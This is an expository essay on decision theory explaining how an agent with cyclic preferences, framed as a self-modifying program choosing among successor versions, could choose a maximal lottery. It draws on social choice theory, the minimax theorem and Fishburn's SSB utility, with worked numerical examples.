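# Maximal lotteries as a way for an agent with cyclic preferences to choose its successor

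## Cyclic preferences and the choice of a successor

Decision theory describes an agent partly by its preferences, meaning which of any two options it would rather have. Most versions of the theory require preferences to be transitive, so an agent that prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. An agent with cyclic preferences might instead prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. One proposal is that such an agent could choose a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over the options such that the agent prefers no other distribution to it. Social choice theorists, who study how groups reach decisions, developed the idea for elections, where majority votes can also form a cycle, but the mathematics also applies to a single agent.

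Consider an agent that can rewrite itself, such as a program with access to its own code. It must adopt one of three modifications, which would turn it into successor a, b or c. It prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so its preferences are cyclic. None of the successors is undefeated, meaning that for each one the agent prefers another available option. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi makes the same point about cycles in general. Whichever option the chooser takes, there is another that the chooser prefers, so the chosen option does not have the highest utility.

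Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe a decision maker with cyclic preferences as "frozen", because for every alternative there is a better one. They add that this experience may lead the decision maker to revise the preferences until the cycle is gone.

An agent could also force a decision by comparing successors two at a time and discarding each loser. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that this procedure ends, but its result depends on the order of the comparisons. If the agent first compares a with c, it keeps c and then rejects it for b. If it starts with a and b, it ends with c. The successor left out of the first comparison wins, and the agent has no reason to start with one pair rather than another.

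### How one agent comes to have a cycle

Cycles are familiar in voting, where the Condorcet paradox shows that a majority can prefer a to b, another majority b to c, and a third c to a, although every voter has a perfectly orderly ranking. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that one agent can reproduce the paradox alone if it judges options on several criteria and lets the majority of criteria decide. Suppose the agent ranks its possible successors on speed, reliability and economy, with 1 as the best rank:

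| | Speed | Reliability | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Successor a ranks above b on speed and economy. Successor b ranks above c on speed and reliability, and c ranks above a on reliability and economy. Each comparison comes out two criteria to one, and the results form a cycle.

The mathematician Kenneth May tested this pattern of ranks on people. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that he presented 62 college students with three hypothetical marriage candidates who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all seventeen chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. May took this as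 evidence that they were following majority rule. This is a good inference, because if carelessness had produced the cycles and either direction had been equally likely, the chance of all seventeen going in the same direction would be about one in 65,000.

The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that utility theory cannot reflect, even approximately, the preferences that people have in many economic situations. An informal study with hypothetical choices, in which nearly three quarters of the participants had transitive preferences, is weak support for such a broad conclusion. But it does show that some people form cyclic preferences when they have three criteria and no fixed way to trade them off, because they choose whichever option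 is better on more criteria, and this section needs only that finding.

Requiring a larger majority does not rule out cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a cautious chooser who prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve criteria. With twelve options, this rule can still produce a cycle. For example, the first criterion could rank the options from 1 to 12, the second from 2 to 12 and then 1, the third from 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Each option then ranks above the next on eleven criteria, and option 12 ranks above option 1 on eleven.

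Other sensible-looking rules have the same defect. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied people who compare job candidates on intelligence first and turn to experience only when the test scores are close, say within three points. Suppose three candidates score 115, 117 and 119 and have seven, three and no years of experience, respectively. The first beats the second on experience, as the second does the third, but the third beats the first on intelligence because their scores differ by four points.

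In these cases the cycle comes from a rule for combining information, and an agent with more time might use a better rule. In contests, however, the cycle can be in the odds themselves. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take an example from the statistician C. R. Blyth, which can be restated with three players who draw their scores independently. The first always scores 3. The second scores 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 5, and the third scores 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 4. The first beats the second with probability 0.6, the second beats the third with probability 0.64, and the third beats the first with probability 0.6. Someone who bets on the likelier winner of each match will therefore have cyclic preferences without having misjudged any match.

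Bar-Hillel and Margalit end by doubting whether these examples show that preferences are cyclic, or only that choices are. The person who bets always prefers the better chance of winning, and only the matches change. The person who counts criteria may have transitive preferences that a quick rule conceals. They admit that they can learn what someone prefers only from what that person chooses, so the suggestion is hard to test. The distinction still matters for a self-modifying agent. If the agent's cycle comes from a shortcut, the agent can drop the shortcut, work out its trade-offs between speed, reliability and economy, and rank its successors. The hard case is the agent that has done this work and still has a cycle, either because it has no trade-offs to find or because it cares about how one option compares with another. Some philosophers think such an agent need not be making a mistake.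 Baumann (2022), for instance, argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

Randomness can reduce the problem for an agent whose comparisons are not fixed. Suppose the agent picks one of the three criteria at random each time it compares two successors. With the table above, each comparison agrees with the cycle with probability 2/3. The agent therefore ends up with the original cycle with probability 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27, a total of 1/3. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no other mixture of rankings makes a cycle more likely, so an agent of this kind avoids the freeze with probability at least 2/3. Randomness doesn't help an agent with fixed comparisons, because its cycle is always present.

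### Whether a self-modifying agent would remove the cycle

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro holds that agents able to modify themselves will become expected utility maximisers, which is a well-known reason to think that the problem will not last. An expected utility maximiser assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability, so it cannot have cyclic preferences. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture drawn from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed among the tendencies of sufficiently advanced systems a drive to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

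The clearest version of this reasoning is in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the 2008 paper. Omohundro reads the expected utility theorem as showing that an agent which does not behave like an expected utility maximiser can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Circular preferences are the simplest case. Someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, using up time and energy. Markets and natural selection act against such weaknesses only when a competitor is already exploiting them. A system that can examine its own structure will look for all its weaknesses and have an incentive to remove them, provided that the repair does not take too many resources. In Omohundro's account, the limit of this process is the rational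 agent of economics.

The argument gives an agent choosing among a, b and c a reason to break the cycle, but no reason to break it at one place rather than another. If the agent gives up its preference for c over a, the remaining order is a, b, c. If it gives up its preference for a over b, the order is b, c, a, and if it gives up its preference for b over c, the order is c, a, b. Choosing where to break the cycle therefore means choosing which successor to favour, and the agent's preferences about that are cyclic.

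Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development, has raised the more basic question of whether the agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. An agent that pays a penny to trade its way around a cycle ends up with what it started with, minus the penny. It considers the loss of the penny bad, but it also considers every trade along the way acceptable or better. Grace asks why it should become coherent because of the first judgement and disregard the others.

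Grace then generalises her argument. Suppose an agent treats an apple as worth both one dollar and two dollars, and a loaf of bread as worth two dollars. The loaf is then worth both one apple and two apples. By chaining such exchanges, the agent can get from almost any bundle of goods to almost any other without accepting a trade it thinks is bad, which implies that it values them all equally. Grace compares this with logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. Such an agent can judge that it would be better to become more coherent, but it can equally judge that it would be better to become less coherent. Grace presents this as a puzzle and asks for a better version of the standard argument. She grants that slightly incoherent people do not seem indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time.

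The argument works only if the agent links its comparisons together, and an agent with cyclic preferences has grounds to refuse, because inferring the value of a third exchange from two others is transitive reasoning. The agent can hold that it prefers a to b and that its views about c have no bearing on that pair. It is then not indifferent between everything. But this reply does not establish Omohundro's conclusion either, because whether the agent would rather keep its cycle or lose it is another pairwise comparison, and its preferences among a, b and c do not determine the result.

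Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the view that there is pressure towards orderly behaviour against criticism from Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* illustrates this pressure with a creature that values a red ball twelve times as much as a blue one. This creature behaves much like one that values the balls inconsistently, but wastes a little less. Such pressure could make agents with cyclic preferences rarer over time, but it would not determine which successor an agent that has a cycle today should choose.

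### An example with numbers

So far the agent's preferences have had a direction and no strength. A comparison strength φ(x,y) is a number that says how strongly the agent prefers x to y. It is positive if the agent prefers x, zero if the two tie, and φ(y,x) = −φ(x,y). The computer scientist Felix Brandt supplies a convenient example. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, considers three alternatives that meet in pairs, each with some probability of beating the other, and takes the strength to be the probability of winning minus the probability of losing:

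| Comparison | Probability that the first wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 | φ(a,b) = 1 |
| b against c | 2/3 | φ(b,c) = 1/3 |
| c against a | 5/6 | φ(c,a) = 2/3 |

Brandt's alternatives can be anything, and the essay applies them to programs that play games against each other, among other cases. Treating the alternatives as an agent's possible successors is a small step beyond the essay. Suppose that a, b and c are game-playing programs and that, of any two, the agent prefers the one that would win a match between them.

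These probabilities could not be shares of criteria in a table like the one above. Any single ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three shares could add up to at most 2, while these probabilities add up to 2½. Matches are not subject to this limit because a program can play differently against different opponents. The example can still represent an agent that weighs criteria if all of Brandt's strengths are halved, which changes neither the direction of any preference nor the ratios between the strengths. Weights of 4/12 for speed, 3/12 for reliability and 5/12 for economy produce exactly these halved strengths. Successor a beats b by 9/12 to 3/12, a margin of 1/2, while b beats c by a margin of 1/6 and c beats a by a margin of 1/3.

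Another way to repair the cycle is to give up the weakest preference, which is for b over c. Without it, the agent would choose c. But the agent still has that preference when it makes the decision, so it would be adopting c while preferring b, if only by 1/3.

All of these attempts assume that the agent must name one successor. It might instead choose at random, with probabilities it sets itself. Its options would then include every lottery over a, b and c, and naming a successor would be a lottery that gives that successor probability 1. For each of these three sure options, there is another option the agent prefers. The question is whether this is also true of every other lottery.

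## The maximal lottery and why one always exists

If the agent compares lotteries by averaging its comparison strengths, at least one lottery is undefeated, meaning that the agent prefers no other lottery to it. For example, an agent that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a can always set the three probabilities to make an undefeated lottery, however strong each preference is. Such a lottery exists for any finite number of options, whether or not the preferences among them contain a cycle. This follows from a theorem about games that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

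### Comparing two lotteries

Let p(x) be the probability that a lottery p gives to option x. To compare p with another lottery q, the agent can imagine drawing one option from each, independently, and noting how strongly it prefers the option from p to the option from q. The average over all possible draws is

φ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y),

where the sum runs over every option x and every option y. As with single options, a positive number means that the agent prefers p, and zero means a tie. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, gives this formula as part of a utility theory that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed, which allows a single agent to have cyclic preferences. An agent needs reasons to compare lotteries in this way, but the existence proof takes the method as given.

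Swapping the two lotteries changes only the sign, so φ(q,p) = −φ(p,q). Setting q = p gives φ(p,p) = −φ(p,p), so φ(p,p) = 0.

When the options are game-playing programs, a program drawn from p beats a program drawn from q with probability 1/2 + φ(p,q)/2, if drawing the same program from both counts as half a win. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion for language models that compete for users' votes.

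In the running example φ(a,b) = 1, φ(b,c) = 1/3 and φ(c,a) = 2/3. The simplest lotteries to try are a fair coin toss between two successors and an equal chance for all three. This table shows how each of them compares with the sure options:

| Lottery | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, 1/2 each | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| b or c, 1/2 each | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| a or c, 1/2 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
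| a, b or c, 1/3 each | −1/9 | 2/9 | −1/9 |

Every row contains a negative number, so for each of these lotteries there is a sure option that the agent prefers. Randomizing is therefore not enough unless the probabilities are right.

A lottery p is maximal if φ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. It is enough to check this for the sure options a, b and c, because φ(p,q) is an average of φ(p,a), φ(p,b) and φ(p,c), weighted by the probabilities in q. If none of these three values is negative, their average can't be negative either. Finding a maximal lottery therefore means finding one whose row in the table would have no negative entry.

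### The comparisons as a game

The proof that such a row exists treats the agent's comparisons as a game between two imaginary players. Each player names a successor without seeing the other's choice. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x,y), and a negative payment goes the other way. In the running example the first player receives 1 for naming a when the second names b, 1/3 for naming b when the second names c, and 2/3 for naming c when the second names a. If the players make the opposite choices, the first player pays the same amount instead, and if both name the same successor, neither pays anything.

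The game is zero-sum because one player gains exactly what the other loses. It is also symmetric because both players have the same options, and swapping their choices would swap their payments. Rock, paper, scissors is the best-known game of this type. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), a paper about elections, calls the corresponding game the "Condorcet game". An agent choosing a successor has no real opponent, so the second player's choices are the alternatives the agent could compare with its own choice.

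Either player may also choose by lottery, in which case φ(p,q) is the average payment. According to von Neumann's minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value v. The first player has a lottery that secures an average of at least v, whatever the second player does, and the second player has a lottery that keeps the first player's average at or below v, whatever the first player does.

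Brandl illustrates the theorem with an asymmetric game. The first player picks one of three rows, and the second picks left or right. The first player's payoffs on the left and right are 0 and 1 in the top row, 2 and 0 in the middle row, and 1 and −1 in the bottom row, which is always worse than the middle row. If the first player chooses the top row with probability 2/3 and the middle row with probability 1/3, the average payoff is 2/3 whichever side the second player picks. If the second player chooses left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3, no row has an average payoff above 2/3. The first player can therefore guarantee an average of 2/3, and the second can prevent a higher one, so the value of the game is 2/3.

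In symbols, the theorem is

max<sub>p</sub> min<sub>q</sub> φ(p,q) = min<sub>q</sub> max<sub>p</sub> φ(p,q).

On the left, the first player commits to a lottery and the second player, knowing it, gives the most damaging reply; on the right, the roles are reversed. Replying is never worse than committing, so the left side cannot be larger than the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, so a player who commits to the best available lottery loses nothing by revealing it.

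### Why the value is zero

In a symmetric game the value must be zero, which Brandt shows with a short chain of equalities. Let v be the most that the first player can secure, so that v = max<sub>p</sub> min<sub>q</sub> φ(p,q). Then:

1. By the minimax theorem, v = min<sub>q</sub> max<sub>p</sub> φ(p,q).
2. Since φ(p,q) = −φ(q,p), this equals min<sub>q</sub> max<sub>p</sub> [−φ(q,p)].
3. Moving a minus sign outside a maximum turns it into a minimum, and the reverse, so this equals −max<sub>q</sub> min<sub>p</sub> φ(q,p).
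4. Apart from the minus sign, this is the definition of v with the letters p and q exchanged. Hence v = −v, and v = 0.

The first player therefore has a lottery p whose average payoff is at least zero against every lottery q. This means φ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every q, so p is a maximal lottery.

The same argument works without algebra. Suppose that for every lottery there were another that the agent preferred. If the first player had to commit to a lottery, the second player could then always reply with one that beat it, so the value of the game to the first player would be negative. By the minimax theorem, the second player would have a single lottery that beat every lottery the first player could choose. This is impossible, because the first player could choose that same lottery, and no lottery beats itself.

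This proof does not require the preferences to be transitive. Brandl notes that Fishburn had already drawn the same conclusion in 1984 about the preferences of a single decision maker, rather than an election. An agent that compares its possible successors in this way is a special case of such a decision maker. Its preferences among lotteries still contain the original cycle, but at least one lottery is undefeated.

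The proof that a maximal lottery exists relies mainly on the minimax theorem. Von Neumann's proof of that theorem was difficult, but Brandl gives a simpler one that starts with symmetric games. Three options are enough to show the main idea. Reversing every preference in the cycle that involves a makes the agent prefer b to both of the others. Reversing the preferences that involve b instead puts c on top, and reversing those that involve c puts a on top. Together with the original cycle, this makes four versions of the problem. There are also four sets with an odd number of options, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a,b,c}. Each set matches one version, because each altered version has a maximal lottery that always picks its top option, and the original cycle has one that uses all three.

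With m options there are 2<sup>m−1</sup> versions and the same number of odd-sized sets. For each odd-sized set, the equations requiring a tie with every option in it have a nonzero solution, though it may include negative numbers. Reversing the right preferences makes those numbers positive, which turns the solution into a maximal lottery for one of the versions. Brandl proves that different sets never lead to the same version. Since there are as many sets as versions, every version, including the one the agent started with, must have a set and therefore a maximal lottery. This argument leaves out certain exceptional games, which Brandl handles by approximating them with ordinary ones.

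### Ties with the options in the support

A maximal lottery never loses to an option, and it exactly ties with every option in its support. To see why, compare the lottery with itself:

0 = φ(p,p) = Σ p(y) φ(p,y).

No term in this sum is negative, because p is maximal. Since the sum is zero, every term must be zero. So φ(p,y) is zero whenever p(y) is positive.

The lottery can strictly beat an option outside its support even if that option is bad in only some comparisons, as the end of the next part shows.

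### The formula for a cycle of three

Let φ(a,b) = α, φ(b,c) = β and φ(c,a) = γ, with all three positive. The tie result suggests looking for a lottery that ties with a, b and c. There is one equation for each:

- Against a: γp(c) − αp(b) = 0
- Against b: αp(a) − βp(c) = 0
- Against c: βp(b) − γp(a) = 0

From the first equation, the probabilities of b and c are in the ratio γ to α. From the second, those of a and c are in the ratio β to α. The probabilities of a, b and c must therefore be proportional to β, γ and α, which also satisfies the third equation. Dividing by the total gives

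p(a) = β/(α+β+γ), p(b) = γ/(α+β+γ), p(c) = α/(α+β+γ).

This lottery is maximal because it ties with every sure option, and in a cycle of three it is the only one.

In the running example α = 1, β = 1/3 and γ = 2/3, which add up to 2. The lottery gives a probability 1/6, b probability 1/3 and c probability 1/2, as Brandt also finds. The comparisons come out as follows:

- Against a: (1/3)(−1) + (1/2)(2/3) = −1/3 + 1/3 = 0
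- Against b: (1/6)(1) + (1/2)(−1/3) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0
- Against c: (1/6)(−2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = −1/9 + 1/9 = 0

A program drawn from this lottery has an even chance against a, against b and against c.

The formula gives each option a probability that depends on the strength of the comparison between the other two. Successor a always beats b, the most one-sided result in the example, but a gets the lowest probability because b beats c by the smallest margin. The strength of a's win over b raises the probability of c instead. As the equation for a shows, the lottery loses heavily to a when it selects b, and only the chance of selecting c, which beats a, can make up for this. The larger α is, the higher the probability of c must be relative to that of b.

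Suppose b improves and now wins a quarter of its matches against a, so that α falls from 1 to 1/2. The probabilities of a, b and c become 2/9, 4/9 and 1/3. The probability of c drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although none of its matches has changed. This is consistent with a general rule Brandt lists, that if x becomes stronger against y, the probability of x relative to that of y does not fall. Here a is half as likely as b both before and after the change.

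An option's average performance is therefore a poor guide to its probability. Successors a and c do equally well on average, each beating the equal-chance lottery by 1/9, but c is three times as likely as a in the maximal lottery. Successor b does worst on average but is still twice as likely as a.

The maximal lottery depends only on the ratios between the strengths. The agent that weighs speed, reliability and economy at 4/12, 3/12 and 5/12 has strengths half as large as Brandt's, so it has the same maximal lottery. If the three criteria count equally, each comparison has the same strength and each successor gets probability 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors.

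Khalaf and colleagues picture the lotteries over three options as points in a triangle, where each corner represents getting one option for certain. The lotteries that tie with a given option form a straight line through its corner. For option a in the running example, these are the lotteries in which the probabilities of b and c are in the ratio 2 to 3. The lines for b and c cross this one at a single point, which is the maximal lottery.

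Because this lottery ties with all three sure options, it also ties with every mixture of them, so in a cycle of three φ(p,q) = 0 for every lottery q. The agent is indifferent between the maximal lottery and a for certain, and between the maximal lottery and b for certain, even though it prefers a to b. Its indifference, like its preferences, is therefore not transitive. The only difference between the maximal lottery and the others is that each of the others loses to something. Whether that is a good enough reason to choose it is a separate question.

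Adding a fourth successor d shows how a maximal lottery can beat an option. Suppose d always beats a but loses to both b and c by 1/3. The old lottery, with probability zero for d, compares with d as follows:

(1/6)(−1) + (1/3)(1/3) + (1/2)(1/3) = 1/9.

The lottery therefore remains maximal and strictly beats d, although d would win every match against a. No equally simple formula exists for more options, but the lottery must still satisfy one inequality, φ(p,y) ≥ 0, for each option y. A computer can efficiently find probabilities that satisfy these inequalities by linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints.

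### When one option beats all the others

The agent randomizes only if there is no option that it strictly prefers to each of the others. Social choice theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. If an option w is a Condorcet winner, then choosing w with probability 1 is a maximal lottery, since no lottery beats it. It is the only maximal lottery, because any other lottery gives some probability to options that lose to w, and any probability it gives to w itself only ties, so it loses to w overall.

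Similar reasoning shows that a maximal lottery never selects an option that loses to all the others. If the lottery gave that option positive probability, the two would have to tie. But every other option beats it, so the lottery could tie with it only by selecting it with certainty, and that lottery would lose to every other option.

Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery from votes on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from language models. The lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest on average of the models compared. They object that this result hides weaker performance in some languages, so they propose lotteries that protect against the worst case across groups of users. Their objection is about which comparisons should count, and it does not affect the result for an agent whose comparison strengths are settled.

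An agent that decides by several criteria could also pick one criterion at random and adopt the successor that ranks first on it. The equivalent method in voting, which picks a voter at random, is called random dictatorship. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) compares it with maximal lotteries in an election where 5/6 of the voters put a first and 1/6 put b first. Random dictatorship gives b a probability of 1/6, while the maximal lottery gives a probability 1, because a majority prefers a to every other candidate.

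The methods also differ when there is a cycle. With the criterion weights above, picking a criterion at random chooses a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/4 and c with probability 5/12. The agent would prefer c for certain to this lottery, by a strength of 5/72. An agent that randomizes in proportion to what it cares about can therefore still end up with a defeated lottery, though the margin here is small.

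### Where the idea comes from

Émile Borel studied symmetric zero-sum games in 1921. Nakayama's *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games* describes how Borel analysed an extended form of rock, paper, scissors and introduced the idea of choosing at random, but did not have the minimax theorem. Borel solved games with a few options and, according to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, suspected that games in general might have no value. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that these games always have a value.

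In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel should be called the initiator of game theory. Von Neumann disagreed, mainly because Borel had not anticipated the equality in the minimax theorem. Borel's work on small games would have been enough for an agent choosing among three successors, since the maximal lottery can then be found by solving three equations, but proving that one exists for any number of options requires von Neumann's theorem.

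Germain Kreweras brought the idea to voting in a 1965 paper, as a way around the Condorcet paradox. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) points out that his version used the direction of each majority but ignored its size. In the running example, this would set all three strengths to 1 and give each successor probability 1/3. An agent that cares about the original strengths would prefer a or c to that lottery.

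Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed the idea further and named maximal lotteries. The procedure uses the ballots to construct a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery" and then draws the winner from it. It can also take the size of each majority into account.

Researchers in several fields later rediscovered the idea. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover called it the game theory procedure in 1992, and the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen called it the game theory method in 2010. Economists and mathematicians studied it in the 1990s, and Roger Myerson suggested the name "bipartisan set" for the options in the support. Machine learning researchers call a maximal lottery a von Neumann winner when an algorithm has to learn from comparisons, and they call the method Nash averaging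 when they use it to rate players in a tournament. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied maximal lotteries to evaluating AI agents.

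## What the agent must think of lotteries

A cycle among a, b and c does not determine how the agent ranks lotteries, so two agents with the same cycle could disagree about whether a coin toss between a and c is better than b. An agent always has a maximal lottery if it averages its comparison strengths over independent draws, but it may have no undefeated lottery if it compares lotteries in some other way.

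### Fishburn's SSB utility

SSB utility is the theory behind the averaging method. The letters stand for skew-symmetric bilinear, which are the technical names for the sign change when two lotteries trade places and for the averaging over both. Kreweras suggested the idea in 1961, and Fishburn independently found axioms for it in 1982. Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, states three axioms, which mention preferences but no strengths:

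- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r ties with q.
- Convexity: if the agent prefers p to q, and prefers p to r or is indifferent between them, then it prefers p to every mixture of q and r. The same holds with the preferences reversed. If p ties with both q and r, it ties with every mixture of them.
- Symmetry: suppose the agent prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and q ties with an even chance of p or r. Then any tie between mixtures of the three remains a tie when p and r trade places.

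An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a skew-symmetric bilinear function φ such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p,q) is positive. The preferences determine φ up to a positive scale factor, so only the ratios between strengths of preference are meaningful.

Symmetry is the hardest of these to motivate, and Fishburn himself was unsure whether to regard it as a convention or as a testable hypothesis. But an agent with a cycle of three can find its undefeated lottery from continuity and convexity alone. Suppose that it cannot state any strengths and can only report preferences and ties. It prefers a to b and b to c, so some mixture of a and c ties with b. It also prefers c to a and a to b, so some mixture of b and c ties with a. Suppose its answers are:

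- b ties with a lottery that gives a probability 1/4 and c probability 3/4.
- a ties with a lottery that gives b probability 2/5 and c probability 3/5.

The first answer puts a and c in the ratio 1 to 3, and the second puts b and c in the ratio 2 to 3. Only the maximal lottery of the running example has both ratios, with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for a, b and c. It ties with b because it is a mixture of b and a lottery that ties with b, and it ties with a for the same reason. Since it ties with both b and the second answer's mixture of b and c, by convexity it also ties with c. Fishburn draws this lottery as the one point inside a triangle that ties with every other point, and the two questions lead to it by a short deduction from the axioms.

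The two answers also determine which mixture of a and b ties with c. It must put probability 1/3 on a and 2/3 on b, and an agent that names any other mixture violates convexity. The axioms therefore restrict the agent considerably, even though they allow cycles. Nakamura (2000) proves in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* that if an agent with continuous and convex preferences has a cycle of any length, it also has a cycle of three lotteries.

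### What the theory gives up

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences are continuous, transitive and independent. Independence means that the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers a mixture of p and a third lottery r to the same mixture of q and r. SSB utility replaces transitivity and independence with convexity and symmetry.

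Expected utility is the special case φ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). The average strength φ(p,q) is then the expected utility of p minus that of q. By Fishburn's test, an agent's preferences have this form exactly when φ(p,q) + φ(q,r) + φ(r,p) is zero for all lotteries p, q and r. A cycle fails the test because all three terms are positive. In the running example they add up to 2.

That agent also violates independence. It prefers a to b, but if it mixes each of them evenly with c, the comparison becomes

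(1/4)φ(a,b) + (1/4)φ(a,c) + (1/4)φ(c,b) = 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/12 = 0.

The preference disappears. If c has probability 3/4 in both mixtures, the preference reverses, and the mixture containing b wins by 1/8. The more often the lotteries produce c, the more it matters that a does badly against c.

Many people without cyclic preferences also violate independence. Fishburn reports an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with 95 respondents. A majority preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This switch violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. SSB utility allows it. For example, let the strength of preference be 1 for $4,000 over $3,000, 5 for $3,000 over nothing and 7 for $4,000 over nothing. The certain $3,000 then wins the first comparison by 0.2,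 and the 20% chance of $4,000 wins the second by 0.1. Under expected utility, the strength for $4,000 over nothing would have to be 6, the sum of the other two, and the switch would not occur.

SSB utility does keep one assumption that matters a great deal for the maximal lottery. The agent must judge a lottery by its probabilities alone, which Fishburn calls the reduction principle. One of his examples is a choice between two bets on the same roll of a die:

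| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Second bet | $500 | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 |

Both bets give the same six amounts with the same probabilities. Some people still prefer the first because it pays more on five faces, while others prefer the second because they dread losing out on $500 if a six comes up. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, compares options face by face in this way. Fishburn and LaValle (1987) discuss axioms for a general version in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

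If an agent compared plans by the successors they select on the same roll of a die, every plan would be defeated by another. Suppose the agent carries out its maximal lottery by adopting *a* on a one, *b* on a two or three, and *c* on the other faces. Another plan adopts *c* on a one, *a* on a two or three, and *b* on the other faces. The agent prefers the second plan's successor on every face, by an average of 11/18. Every plan can be defeated this way, because for every successor there is another that the agent prefers. The maximal lottery is undefeated only because the agent treats the draws from the two lotteries as independent.

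### Undefeated lotteries without strengths

Brandl suggests that economists have insisted on transitivity mainly because it guarantees an undefeated option. The economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuity and convexity can also guarantee one. His theorem applies to choices from a compact convex set, which is bounded, includes its boundary, and contains every mixture of its members. The lotteries over finitely many successors form such a set. For three successors, it is the triangle from the previous section.

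Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, state the theorem for preferences that are continuous and convex in every respect, and note that Sonnenschein needed less. It is enough that, for every lottery p:

- the lotteries that the agent prefers to p form a convex set, so that a mixture of two lotteries better than p is also better than p;
- the lotteries that lose to p form an open set, so that a lottery that loses to p still does after a small enough change in its probabilities.

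A short proof shows where each condition is used. If every lottery lost to some other, the sets of lotteries that lose to each q would together cover the triangle. Since these sets are open and the triangle is compact, finitely many of them would cover it. We could then map each lottery p to a mixture of those of the corresponding lotteries q that the agent prefers to p, with weights that change continuously with p. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from the triangle to itself leaves at least one point in place. At that point, p would be a mixture of lotteries that the agent prefers to p. By convexity, the agent would then prefer p to itself, which is impossible.

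This proof uses no strengths and no symmetry, so the existence of an undefeated lottery does not depend on the averaging formula.

Brandl and Brandt also offer a reason for having continuous and convex preferences. They consider an agent that chooses from menus containing every mixture of their members, and they impose two consistency conditions. If the agent chooses a lottery from a menu, it must also choose that lottery from any smaller menu that contains it. If it chooses the same lottery from two menus, it must also choose that lottery from the menu that combines them and all mixtures of their members. For an agent whose choices vary continuously with the menu, these conditions hold exactly when it chooses undefeated lotteries under some continuous and convex preference relation. This is a good argument for an agent that can always choose, but it has less force against one that freezes,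 because Brandl and Brandt assume that the agent chooses something from every menu.

### An agent that dislikes lotteries

An agent might have the usual cycle but rank every genuine lottery, meaning one that could produce at least two different successors, below every sure option. Then there is no undefeated option, because each sure option loses to another and every genuine lottery loses to all three sure options.

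Sonnenschein's theorem does not apply because these preferences are not convex. The agent prefers both a and b to a coin toss between them, so convexity would require it to prefer the coin toss to itself. The theorem's other condition can still hold. If the agent is indifferent among genuine lotteries, the options it ranks below a are b and all the genuine lotteries, and this set is open. But the preferences violate continuity in the fuller sense that Brandl and Brandt use, because the agent prefers c to a but prefers a to a lottery that gives c a probability of 99.9999% and a the rest.

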